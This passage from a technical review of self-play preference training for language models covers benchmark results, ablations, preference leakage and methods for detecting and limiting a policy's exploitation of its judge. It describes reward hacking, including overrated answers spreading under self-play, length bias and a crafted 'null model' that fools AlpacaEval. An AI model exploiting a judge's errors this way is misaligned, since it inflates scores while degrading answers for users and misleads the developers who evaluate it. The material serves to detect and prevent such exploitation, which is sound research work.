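The main finding held up on models other than the one the procedure's inventors used, with AlpacaEval scores rising by a similar amount. DNO's lead over offline DPO is harder to interpret. For Llama, it is 8.3 points against GPT-4o but 3.8 against GPT-4-0613, where offline DPO also beats the first two DNO iterations. The comparison also mixes the effect of iterating with the effect of better data, because offline DPO trained on UltraFeedback's original answers, many of them from weaker models, while DNO had new gold responses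 from GPT-4o.

In this experiment, GPT-4o wrote the gold responses, judged the training candidates, supplied one set of opposing answers and evaluated the finished policies. The trained 8B policy could therefore have learned GPT-4o's preferences, while Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had none of this training, so the 8B policy's higher score doesn't show that it is the stronger model. Against GPT-4o itself, the final Llama policy won 388 comparisons, lost 416 and tied one, which is statistical parity with GPT-4o as the judge.

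Tsai and colleagues also ran SPPO, which finished at 31.28%, and online DPO, which finished at 29.92%. Both scores are below the starting model's. They tried only two learning rates for each method and draw no conclusion about either, so these results are not reliable evidence against SPPO.

#### Open-weight judges

In a second set of runs, a larger open-weight model from the policy's own family replaced GPT-4o as the judge. With Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the judge, the Llama policy reached 40.13% against GPT-4o, keeping 62% of the gain it made with the original judge. Against GPT-4-0613, it kept 45%. With Mistral Large 2 as the judge, the Mistral policy reached 16.30% against GPT-4o, keeping 82% of its original gain, and matched the original run against GPT-4-0613.

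A developer evidently doesn't need a proprietary judge. Whether they need a proprietary teacher is less clear, because Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the gold responses in these runs. They also cannot tell why the Llama policy did worse. The 70B judge may have been less accurate, or GPT-4o as evaluator may favor policies trained using GPT-4o.

In the Mistral run, the last two of the three iterations did not improve the model's score against GPT-4o, which was 16.40% after the first, 14.29% after the second and 16.30% after the third.

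#### Ablations

Tsai and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using the Llama policy and GPT-4o as judge:

| Variant | LC, GPT-4o | Raw, GPT-4o | LC, GPT-4-0613 | Raw, GPT-4-0613 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full DNO-Prct | 43.90 | 41.77 | 69.46 | 64.21 |
| No gold responses | 36.97 | 40.91 | 55.36 | 66.15 |
| Gold response always wins (SPIN rule) | 35.17 | 41.99 | 50.30 | 66.81 |
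| Only pairs the gold response won (DNO-Restrictive) | 37.98 | 38.62 | 60.16 | 60.51 |
| No pairs from earlier iterations | 35.00 | 41.61 | 50.10 | 67.45 |

On LC win rate, every part seems to matter a great deal. The pair rules rank in the same order as in the original experiments, with the full rule first and SPIN last, but the full rule's lead over DNO-Restrictive grew from 1.0 point to 5.9.

Nearly all of the full method's benefit appears only after the length correction. In raw win rate, three of the four variants are within a point of the full method against GPT-4o, and the same three beat it against GPT-4-0613. The full method's answers were the longest of the five, averaging 5,324 characters, and nobody has checked whether the correction works for answers that long.

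The variant without old pairs started from a different checkpoint, so it should be compared with a run from that checkpoint that includes them. It scores 9.9 LC points and 3.5 raw points lower than that run when judged against GPT-4o. All four of its scores are lower in this comparison, which makes look-back the best supported component.

Every result comes from a single run, but three runs with nominally similar settings give some indication of how much results can vary. All three used five samples per prompt, a two-point margin, gold responses and look-back, and their LC win rates against GPT-4o were 45.32%, 43.90% and 37.72%. The lowest came from a separate pipeline that capped training at 2,000 steps per iteration, but the cap probably had little effect, because the run's 55,402 pairs fill only about 1,700 batches of 32. Differences in code may explain the spread. Even so, the 7.6-point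 range is about as large as most of the ablation effects.

The number of samples made little difference. With one, three, five and seven answers per prompt, the LC win rates were 44.90%, 45.96%, 43.90% and 44.15%. The one-sample result counts against explaining DNO's gains by self-play, because the policy had no pairs of its own answers to compare and learned only from comparisons with GPT-4o's gold response. It did as well as with five samples, using 6,733 pairs instead of 68,524. Dropping the gold responses lowered the win rate by 6.9 points. If repeated runs confirmed this pattern, the gains would be due more to GPT-4o's responses than to self-play.

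### What an AlpacaEval score can establish

Preference leakage is an evaluator's tendency to favor policies trained on data written by the evaluator itself or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues, cited by Tsai and colleagues, measured an average leakage score of about 24% when one model both wrote the training data and evaluated the policies. The score was about 3% to 9% when two different models from the same family did this.

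These percentages come from other experiments, so subtracting them from a DNO score would make no sense. They cast the most doubt on the DNO results, because a GPT-4 model was both teacher and evaluator. In the re-implementation, GPT-4o's response was the winner in 23% to 67% of the new pairs, depending on the iteration. SPPO and S-SPPO trained without GPT-4, so their gains are less open to this objection.

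The evaluator behind every row of the first table can also be fooled. Zheng, Pang and colleagues built a "null model" that ignores the instruction and always returns the same text, which they crafted to fool the evaluator. It achieved an LC win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, more than twice SPPO's best score. A high score is therefore compatible with worthless answers and can't establish quality on its own. This doesn't mean that SPPO or DNO policies cheat, and three iterations of ordinary training are unlikely to find such a text.

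Overlap between training and test prompts is a smaller concern. Tsai and colleagues found 13 of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions word for word in UltraFeedback, which SPPO and the main DNO run also used. They did not search for near-duplicates. The 13 exact matches could change a raw win rate by at most 1.6 points.

Accuracy tests don't use a model to judge answers, and scores on them changed little. SPPO raised the average over the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard from 65.74 to 66.40 on Mistral and from 68.37 to 70.29 on Llama. DNO raised it from 65.2 to 67.5, although its mathematics score fell. Longer answers and disagreements between judges also make the benchmark gains harder to interpret.

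### Controls for a convincing test

The existing experiments already suggest most of what a better one would need:

1. **One change at a time.** Every method should start from the same checkpoint and see the same prompts, judge and candidate answers, with an equal number of tuning trials. The gap between the two DPO runs shows how misleading a poorly tuned baseline can be.
2. **Repeated runs.** If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, it takes seven runs per method before a 2.1-point lead like SPPO's over Snorkel is distinguishable from zero. At S-SPPO's pace of 66 minutes per iteration, fourteen runs of three iterations would take about 46 hours on eight H100s, which is affordable.
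3. **Baselines without the game.** These include picking the judge's favorite from many samples, supervised training on the teacher's answers, and offline DPO on the first iteration's pairs with the same number of updates. Tsai and colleagues name the last of these as the way to test whether sampling again in each iteration adds anything.
4. **Independent evaluation.** The evaluator should come from outside the families of the judge and the teacher, and people should label a sample of the answers. Neither the evaluator nor the benchmark prompts should play any part in choosing settings or checkpoints.

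Testing the game-theoretic idea itself requires one more comparison. It would pair a game-theoretic loss and an ordinary loss with each of two equally accurate judges, only one of which can represent cyclic preferences. If cyclic preferences are the reason these methods work, switching to that judge should help the game-theoretic loss more than the ordinary one. The INPO experiments come closest to this design, and their results are mixed. Replacing the reward model with the pairwise judge added 5.0 points for INPO and 0.2 for iterative DPO on AlpacaEval, but 3.1 for INPO and 5.4 for iterative DPO on Arena-Hard.

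## Detecting and limiting exploitation of the preference model

Self-play raises the probability of any answer that the preference model prefers, including those it prefers only by mistake. Over-optimization begins when raising the win rate under this model no longer improves real quality, or starts to reduce it. A small calculation shows how quickly this can happen and why the win rates from training don't reveal it.

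### An overrated answer

Suppose the starting model gives a bad answer with probability 0.0001. The preference model gives this answer a 90% chance of beating any other answer, and gives the other answers a 50% chance against each other. People would prefer the bad answer only 10% of the time. If its current probability is p, its win rate against the policy is 0.9(1 − p) + 0.5p, while every other answer's is 0.5(1 − p) + 0.1p. The difference is 0.4 for any p, so each exact self-play update raises the bad answer's log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], by 0.4η.

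The bad answer's log-odds start at −9.21. Its probability passes one half on the 24th update at η = 1 and on the fifth at η = 5. The early growth at η = 1 is easy to miss because the probability is only 0.5% after ten updates, but it reaches 23% after twenty and 94% after thirty.

After thirty updates, the policy beats the starting model 88% of the time according to the judge, but 12% of the time according to people. During training, the judge compares the policy with itself, so the average win rate is always 50%. A developer has to compare the policy with a fixed opponent to see any change in win rate, and use a different evaluator to see that the policy has become worse.

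In the regularized game, the bad answer's log-odds at equilibrium are −9.21 + 0.4/τ. A penalty of τ = 0.1 keeps its probability near 0.5%, but the probability exceeds 50% when τ is below about 0.043. At τ = 0.008, the value from the summarization experiment, the policy would give the bad answer almost every time.

The penalty works much less well against a flaw that is already common. Suppose the judge makes the same mistake about padded answers, which make up 10% of the starting model's answers. Their log-odds start at −2.2, and with τ = 0.1 they can rise to 1.8, which means 86% of all answers are padded. Excess length is this kind of flaw, because every chat model sometimes writes more than it needs to.

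Real training is less regular than this calculation. An SPPO iteration samples about 100,000 answers, so a flaw that has probability 0.0001 on every prompt would appear about ten times. Each time, SPPO would probably keep the flawed answer as the winner, with an estimated win rate of 0.82 and a target of 320 nats. Whether ten examples are enough to spread the flaw depends on how the network generalizes.

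### When the judge and the benchmarks disagree

Wu and colleagues used PairRM to compare all their Mistral policies with one another. Each iteration of DPO, IPO and SPPO beat the one before. Other measurements did not improve as steadily. GSM8K, in the last column, is a test of grade-school math problems with known answers.

| Policy | AlpacaEval LC | Average length (characters) | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
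| Mistral-7B, start | 17.11 | 1,676 | 41.93 |
| DPO iteration 1 | 23.81 | 1,723 | 40.33 |
| DPO iteration 2 | 24.23 | 2,028 | 39.95 |
| DPO iteration 3 | 22.30 | 2,189 | 32.30 |
| IPO iteration 1 | 23.78 | 1,693 | 43.75 |
| IPO iteration 2 | 21.08 | 2,660 | 39.20 |
| IPO iteration 3 | 20.06 | 2,760 | 37.45 |
| SPPO iteration 1 | 24.79 | 1,855 | 43.82 |
| SPPO iteration 2 | 26.89 | 2,019 | 44.35 |
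| SPPO iteration 3 | 28.53 | 2,163 | 42.68 |
| Snorkel's DPO model | 26.39 | 2,736 | 36.77 |

IPO is the clearest case. Its third iteration beat SPPO's under PairRM but trailed it by 8.5 points on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge. PairRM is more likely to be wrong here, because IPO also trailed by 5 points on GSM8K, where no model judges the answers. The disagreement between PairRM and GPT-4 wouldn't be enough to show this, since GPT-4 has biases too.

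Wu and colleagues think IPO exploited PairRM's bias toward long answers. The table supports this only in part. Snorkel's model writes answers almost as long as IPO's but scores 6 points higher on AlpacaEval, and DPO's third iteration writes answers about as long as SPPO's but scores 6 points lower. Their reranking experiment also shows that a preference for length can't be the whole explanation. When PairRM chose the best of 16 answers from the starting model, the chosen answers averaged 1,529 characters, shorter than the model's usual 1,676. PairRM may prefer length only in some kinds of answer, or it may have been rejecting a few very long failures.

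#### Losses in mathematics

DPO lost 9.6 points on GSM8K while it kept winning under PairRM. The test has about 1,300 problems, so the standard error of one score is about 1.4 points, and the loss is too large to be sampling noise. It is also specific to GSM8K, since DPO's average on the leaderboard's other five tests rose from 70.5 to 71.0.

DNO shows the same pattern. In the main run by Rosset and colleagues, GSM8K accuracy fell from 63.5% to 57.2%, 56.2% and finally 54.2%. Accuracy fell further in their SPIN run, to 44.8%, even though SPIN has no judge to exploit. At least part of the loss must therefore come from something other than exploiting the judge, such as contrastive training on general chat prompts.

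Wu and colleagues suggest an "alignment tax", where training on preferences can reduce some general abilities. The GSM8K score may also have dropped because the policy stopped following the expected answer format, even if it can still do the math. Regrading the saved answers with a more flexible rule would show how much of the drop is due to formatting.

#### Longer answers

The average length of the DNO policy's training answers jumped from 162 words to 671 after one iteration, then fell to 361 after the next. In DNO-Restrictive, where only the teacher's answers could win, the average rose from 162 words to 359, then fell to 256. Rosset and colleagues say the jump in DNO wasted computation on a spurious signal, and they wish they could control it better.

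Some of the growth in length may have been justified. An answer of 162 words can leave out much of what a difficult question requires, and the rubric gave points for completeness before it gave one for concision. The standard deviation after the first iteration was 546 words, so very long answers probably raised the mean above the typical length, as they did for the Llama policy in the re-implementation by Tsai and colleagues. They point out that growing length doesn't prove exploitation, although exploitation would produce the same growth.

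#### Falling scores for fixed answers

The gold responses' rubric scores also fell in the re-implementation, as they had in the original run described earlier. GPT-4o's average score for its own fixed responses fell from 4.86 to 4.26 over the Llama run and from 5.03 to 4.66 over the Mistral run. As in the original run, the cause could be harder prompts in later iterations or the better answers scored alongside the gold responses.

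A developer can easily separate these two explanations by having the judge score the same gold responses to the same prompts twice, first next to answers from the first policy and then next to answers from the last policy. If the gold scores fall only when the last policy's answers are present, the scoring is relative. People would still have to decide whether the newer answers are actually better.

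#### AlpacaEval up, MT-Bench down

In the larger DNO run, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 14.61% at iteration 2 to 33.05% at iteration 6, while the MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 6.97. Answers became slightly shorter over this period, so length doesn't explain the higher win rate. A GPT-4 model judged both benchmarks, and GPT-4-Turbo was also the training judge, which makes it harder to attribute the diverging scores to one model's preferences.

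If scores on MT-Bench's 80 questions vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, a drop of 0.45 is about one and a half standard errors, ignoring that both policies answered the same questions. Each MT-Bench question also has a follow-up, unlike those in AlpacaEval. In the DNO run, the score fell by 0.34 on the opening questions and by 0.58 on the follow-ups. Chen and colleagues report in the S-SPPO paper that, between its first and third iterations, SPPO's Llama policy rose from 8.29 to 8.36 on the opening questions but fell from 7.73 to 7.49 on the follow-ups. Training mainly on single questions could make a model worse at longer conversations even if it isn't exploiting the judge.

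### What best-of-16 reranking can show

Wu and colleagues claim that SPPO did not over-optimize against PairRM, because PairRM could still improve the results after training. When they sampled 16 answers per prompt from the final policy and returned the one PairRM ranked highest, the LC win rate rose from 28.53% to 32.13%. If the policy had learned to exploit PairRM's mistakes, further selection by PairRM should have made the answers worse.

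This is reasonable evidence that PairRM could still tell better answers from worse ones among those the policy was giving. It also rules out some serious failures. Applying the same test to the overrated answer from the earlier example shows which ones, assuming η = 1 and measuring the human win rate against an ordinary answer:

| Updates | Bad answers without reranking | Bad answers after best-of-16 | Human win rate lost by reranking |
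| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.5% | 8.3% | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 23% | 98.5% | 30 points |
| 30 | 94% | 100% | 2.3 points |
| 40 | 99.9% | 100% | under 0.1 points |

The test is very sensitive while the flaw is spreading, because 16 samples are likely to include at least one flawed answer, which the judge will pick. Once nearly every answer has the flaw, reranking can no longer lower quality by selecting for it. If the flawed answers also differ in ways that the judge assesses correctly, reranking will improve them, and the test will give a positive result even though nearly all of the policy's answers are flawed. The test cannot detect a tendency that all 16 answers share, such as excessive length or a confident tone.

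The results for other policies also weaken the claim. Reranking improved Snorkel's DPO model by 3.6 points, the same gain as for SPPO's final policy, even though Snorkel's model had lost 5 points on GSM8K and its answers were 63% longer than the starting model's. If that gain is evidence that SPPO did not exploit the judge, it is also evidence that Snorkel's model did not. The gain was 5.3 points for the starting model and 3.9, 4.3 and 3.6 points for SPPO's three iterations. Each gain has a standard error of roughly 2 points if the two evaluations are independent, so the apparent decline in the judge's usefulness could be noise.

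Reranking also shifts the distribution of answers less than training does. Choosing the best of n samples shifts it by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16. A positive result is therefore weak evidence of what another full iteration would do. Because GPT-4 measured the improvement, a bias it shares with PairRM would be counted as better quality.

A stronger version of the test would rerank with several values of n, such as 4, 16, 64 and 256, and have people or an unrelated judge compare the selected answers. If quality rose up to n = 16 and then fell, that would show where PairRM's ranking stops being reliable.

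### Over-optimization curves for reward models

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and concern models that score one answer at a time. A large reward model took the place of people and labeled the data for smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the large model's score, called the gold score. (It has nothing to do with DNO's gold responses.)

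The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted these curves to the change in gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at e times the peak distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

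Wu and colleagues in effect argue that the slope of such a curve is still positive at SPPO's final policy, so the peak must lie further on. That would follow if reranking continued along the same path as training. But the two fitted curves have different shapes, which is a good reason not to infer one from the other.

Pairwise self-play could make the problem worse than it is in this setting. Against a fixed opponent, the win rate can't exceed one, so an exploit eventually stops raising it. In self-play, the opponent improves by the judge's standard along with the policy, so this limit doesn't slow the exploit, and the overrated answer keeps its 0.4 advantage at every update.

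The SPPO and DNO papers plot scores against iterations, which doesn't show how far each policy moved. The nine-iteration SPPO run by Tang and colleagues, which peaked at the third iteration, comes closer to the older curves. A comparable curve requires measuring each checkpoint's KL divergence from the starting model and its win rate against that model under both the training judge and an independent evaluator. The divergence is easy to estimate by averaging log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over answers sampled from the current policy.

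### Checks to run during training

#### A held-out judge

The second judge should be as independent as the evaluator described earlier. It also needs different training data, because two judges trained on the same labels can share the same errors. Tang and colleagues did something similar when they scored RSPO policies with ArmoRM, a separate reward model that rates qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. They found that RSPO also improved on SPPO by this measure.

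A difference between the two judges that grows from one iteration to the next is a better sign of exploitation than a constant difference, which may only reflect different standards. With 1,000 held-out prompts, the standard error of a win rate is at most 1.6 percentage points, so a new policy that wins 55% of comparisons with its predecessor under the training judge and 45% under the other has clearly failed the check.

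#### Matched length

Tsai and colleagues recommend comparing policies at equal length. One way is to sample several answers per prompt from both policies and compare only pairs whose lengths differ by less than 10%. If the new policy's advantage disappears, its gain depended on length.

The opposite result needs more care. Matching selects the short answers of a wordy policy and the long answers of a brief one, which may not be typical of either policy. The length-controlled win rate uses all the answers, but relies on a regression that may not hold for answers several times longer than the baseline's. Reporting the raw, length-controlled and matched results together makes such a failure easier to notice.

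#### Capability tests

Developers should test every checkpoint, including the starting model, on problems with known answers in mathematics, code and precise instruction following. To distinguish exploitation from the side effects of training, they can also test a control policy trained with the same loss and number of updates but without the judge's preferences, for example on pairs labeled by the SPIN rule. If both policies' scores fall by the same amount, the judge is probably not the cause. Saving the full answers lets developers check for formatting errors later.

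#### Human spot checks

A random sample estimates how often the judge is wrong but is a poor way to find a rare exploit. After ten updates in the earlier example, 100 random answers would have a 42% chance of including the bad answer. Among 100 best-of-16 winners, it would almost certainly appear, on average about eight times. People should read the judge's top-ranked answers as well as a random sample, without knowing which group each answer came from.

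Pairs where the judge is very confident but the held-out judge disagrees are also worth inspecting, as are pairs of near-identical answers where the judge strongly prefers one. Chen and colleagues found that PairRM has this second weakness. These selected pairs can show what kind of mistake the policy is learning, but estimating the overall error rate requires a random sample. If a flaw appears in none of 300 random answers, the 95% upper limit on its frequency is about 1%.

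### Remedies and their measured effects

Most published results for remedies are LC win rates on AlpacaEval, which measure exploitation only indirectly because a higher score may come from better tuning rather than less exploitation. In the table, S-SPPO and its SPPO baseline share one evaluator setting, so their scores differ from those given above.

| Remedy | Policy | LC without | LC with | Average length, without → with |
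| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RSPO's penalty | Mistral-7B | 28.5 | 35.4 | – |
| RSPO's penalty | Llama-3-8B | 38.77 | 43.66 | – |
| RSPO's penalty | Gemma | 50.54 | 51.83 | – |
| S-SPPO | Mistral-7B | 34.90 | 36.13 | 2,294 → 2,326 |
| S-SPPO | Llama-3-8B | 44.79 | 47.46 | 2,128 → 2,287 |
| Stopping DPO at iteration 2 | Mistral-7B | 22.30 | 24.23 | 2,189 → 2,028 |
| Stopping IPO at iteration 1 | Mistral-7B | 20.06 | 23.78 | 2,760 → 1,693 |
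| SPPO win rates from two answers | Mistral-7B | 28.53 | 28.26 | 2,163 → 1,961 |

#### Penalties and early stopping

RSPO has the largest gains, but they vary a good deal between models, and its penalty was tuned separately for each model. The Nash-MD, IPO-MD and INPO experiments provide weaker evidence for other ways of keeping a policy near the starting model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence and acted much like early stopping. In the overrated-answer example, the penalized equilibrium at τ = 0.1 is exactly the policy that unpenalized self-play reaches after ten updates at η = 1. A penalty has the practical advantage of keeping the policy near that point if training continues, but it restrains good and bad changes alike.

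Early stopping requires no extra training and would have helped both baselines in the SPPO experiments. Besides the gains in the table, it would have kept GSM8K at 39.95 instead of 32.30 for DPO, and at 43.75 instead of 37.45 for IPO. PairRM could not have shown when to stop, since it preferred every new iteration. The stopping point also depends on the evaluator. In the larger DNO run, training would have stopped at iteration 2 based on MT-Bench scores but continued to iteration 6 based on AlpacaEval scores. A developer should choose the stopping rule before the run and report the final score on prompts not used to decide when to stop, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high.

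#### Correcting the judge's scores

S-SPPO weakens the training signal when two answers are similar. At the third iteration on Llama, it scored 8.22 on MT-Bench against SPPO's 7.93, and 31.5% on Arena-Hard against 29.8%. Both gains are small for those benchmarks. The method doesn't address length, and its answers were longer than SPPO's in both rows of the table. It also wouldn't stop training from favoring an overrated answer that looks very different from its competitors.

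Length needs its own correction. With a judge that outputs a score s(y, y′), one option is to subtract a length term before converting the score to a probability:

s_adj(y, y′) = s(y, y′) − c · [length(y) − length(y′)]

Swapping the answers flips the sign of the length term. If s also changes sign, the adjusted probabilities for the two orders still sum to one, and the game keeps its structure. Developers can choose c using human labels on pairs of answers with unequal length. If c is too large, the policy will leave out useful detail. The best value may differ between a factual question and a request for an essay.

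Some ordinary settings also affect answer length. When Wu and colleagues estimated SPPO's win rates from two answers instead of five, the final answers were 9% shorter. The LC win rate barely changed, but the raw win rate fell from 31.02% to 28.22%, which suggests that the extra raw wins with five came mostly from length. In Tsai and colleagues' sweep, raising the rubric margin from 1 to 5 shortened answers from 2,978 to 2,542 characters, though having fewer training pairs may explain the difference.

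#### Risk-sensitive games

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales et al., 2026) replaces an answer's average win rate with a measure that gives more weight to its bad results. One such measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages only the worst outcomes, for example the worst quarter. Under CVaR, an answer that beats most opponents easily but loses badly to a few scores lower than one with steadier results.

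In one experiment, policies were trained on safety data, and an answer won only if it was both preferred to its opponent's and safer. On the worst 12.5% of random prompts, the best risk-sensitive policy won 37.1% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the corresponding ordinary method. The reported uncertainties are 9.5 and 12.3 points, respectively, and with 100 prompts the worst 12.5% is only about a dozen. Across four groups of prompts, the five risk-sensitive variants improved the average result on the worst quarter by 0.7, 5.0, 0.2, 2.0 and 0.3 points, so only one of them made a large gain.

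These experiments concern uneven performance more than the judge's mistakes, and the method offers no protection against a uniformly overrated answer. In the earlier example, the bad answer's win probability is exactly 0.4 higher than an ordinary answer's against every opponent. The risk measures in this framework are translation invariant, so adding 0.4 to every outcome adds 0.4 to the result. The bad answer therefore keeps its full advantage and spreads as fast as before. Risk sensitivity could help only where the judge's error is uneven enough that the overrated answer still loses clearly to some opponents.

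#### Retraining the judge

New human labels are the only remedy here that corrects the judge's mistake. The SPPO, RSPO, S-SPPO and DNO experiments all kept their judges fixed, so they did not measure the effect of new labels.

The choice of pairs to label strongly affects how many comparisons include the bad answer. After ten updates in the example, 400 random pairs would include about four comparisons between the bad answer and an ordinary one. Pairing each prompt's best-of-16 winner with a random answer would produce about 33. Mixing both kinds of pairs is safer, because a judge trained only on answers it previously ranked highest may become less accurate on ordinary ones.

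Correcting the judge doesn't immediately correct the policy. If the new judge gives the bad answer its true 10% chance of winning, the answer's log-odds fall by 0.4η per update, so removing it takes as many updates as it took to spread. Returning to a checkpoint from before the problem began is faster. The new judge also defines a new game, so the developer has to remeasure the old checkpoints' win rates with the new judge before comparing them with those of later policies.
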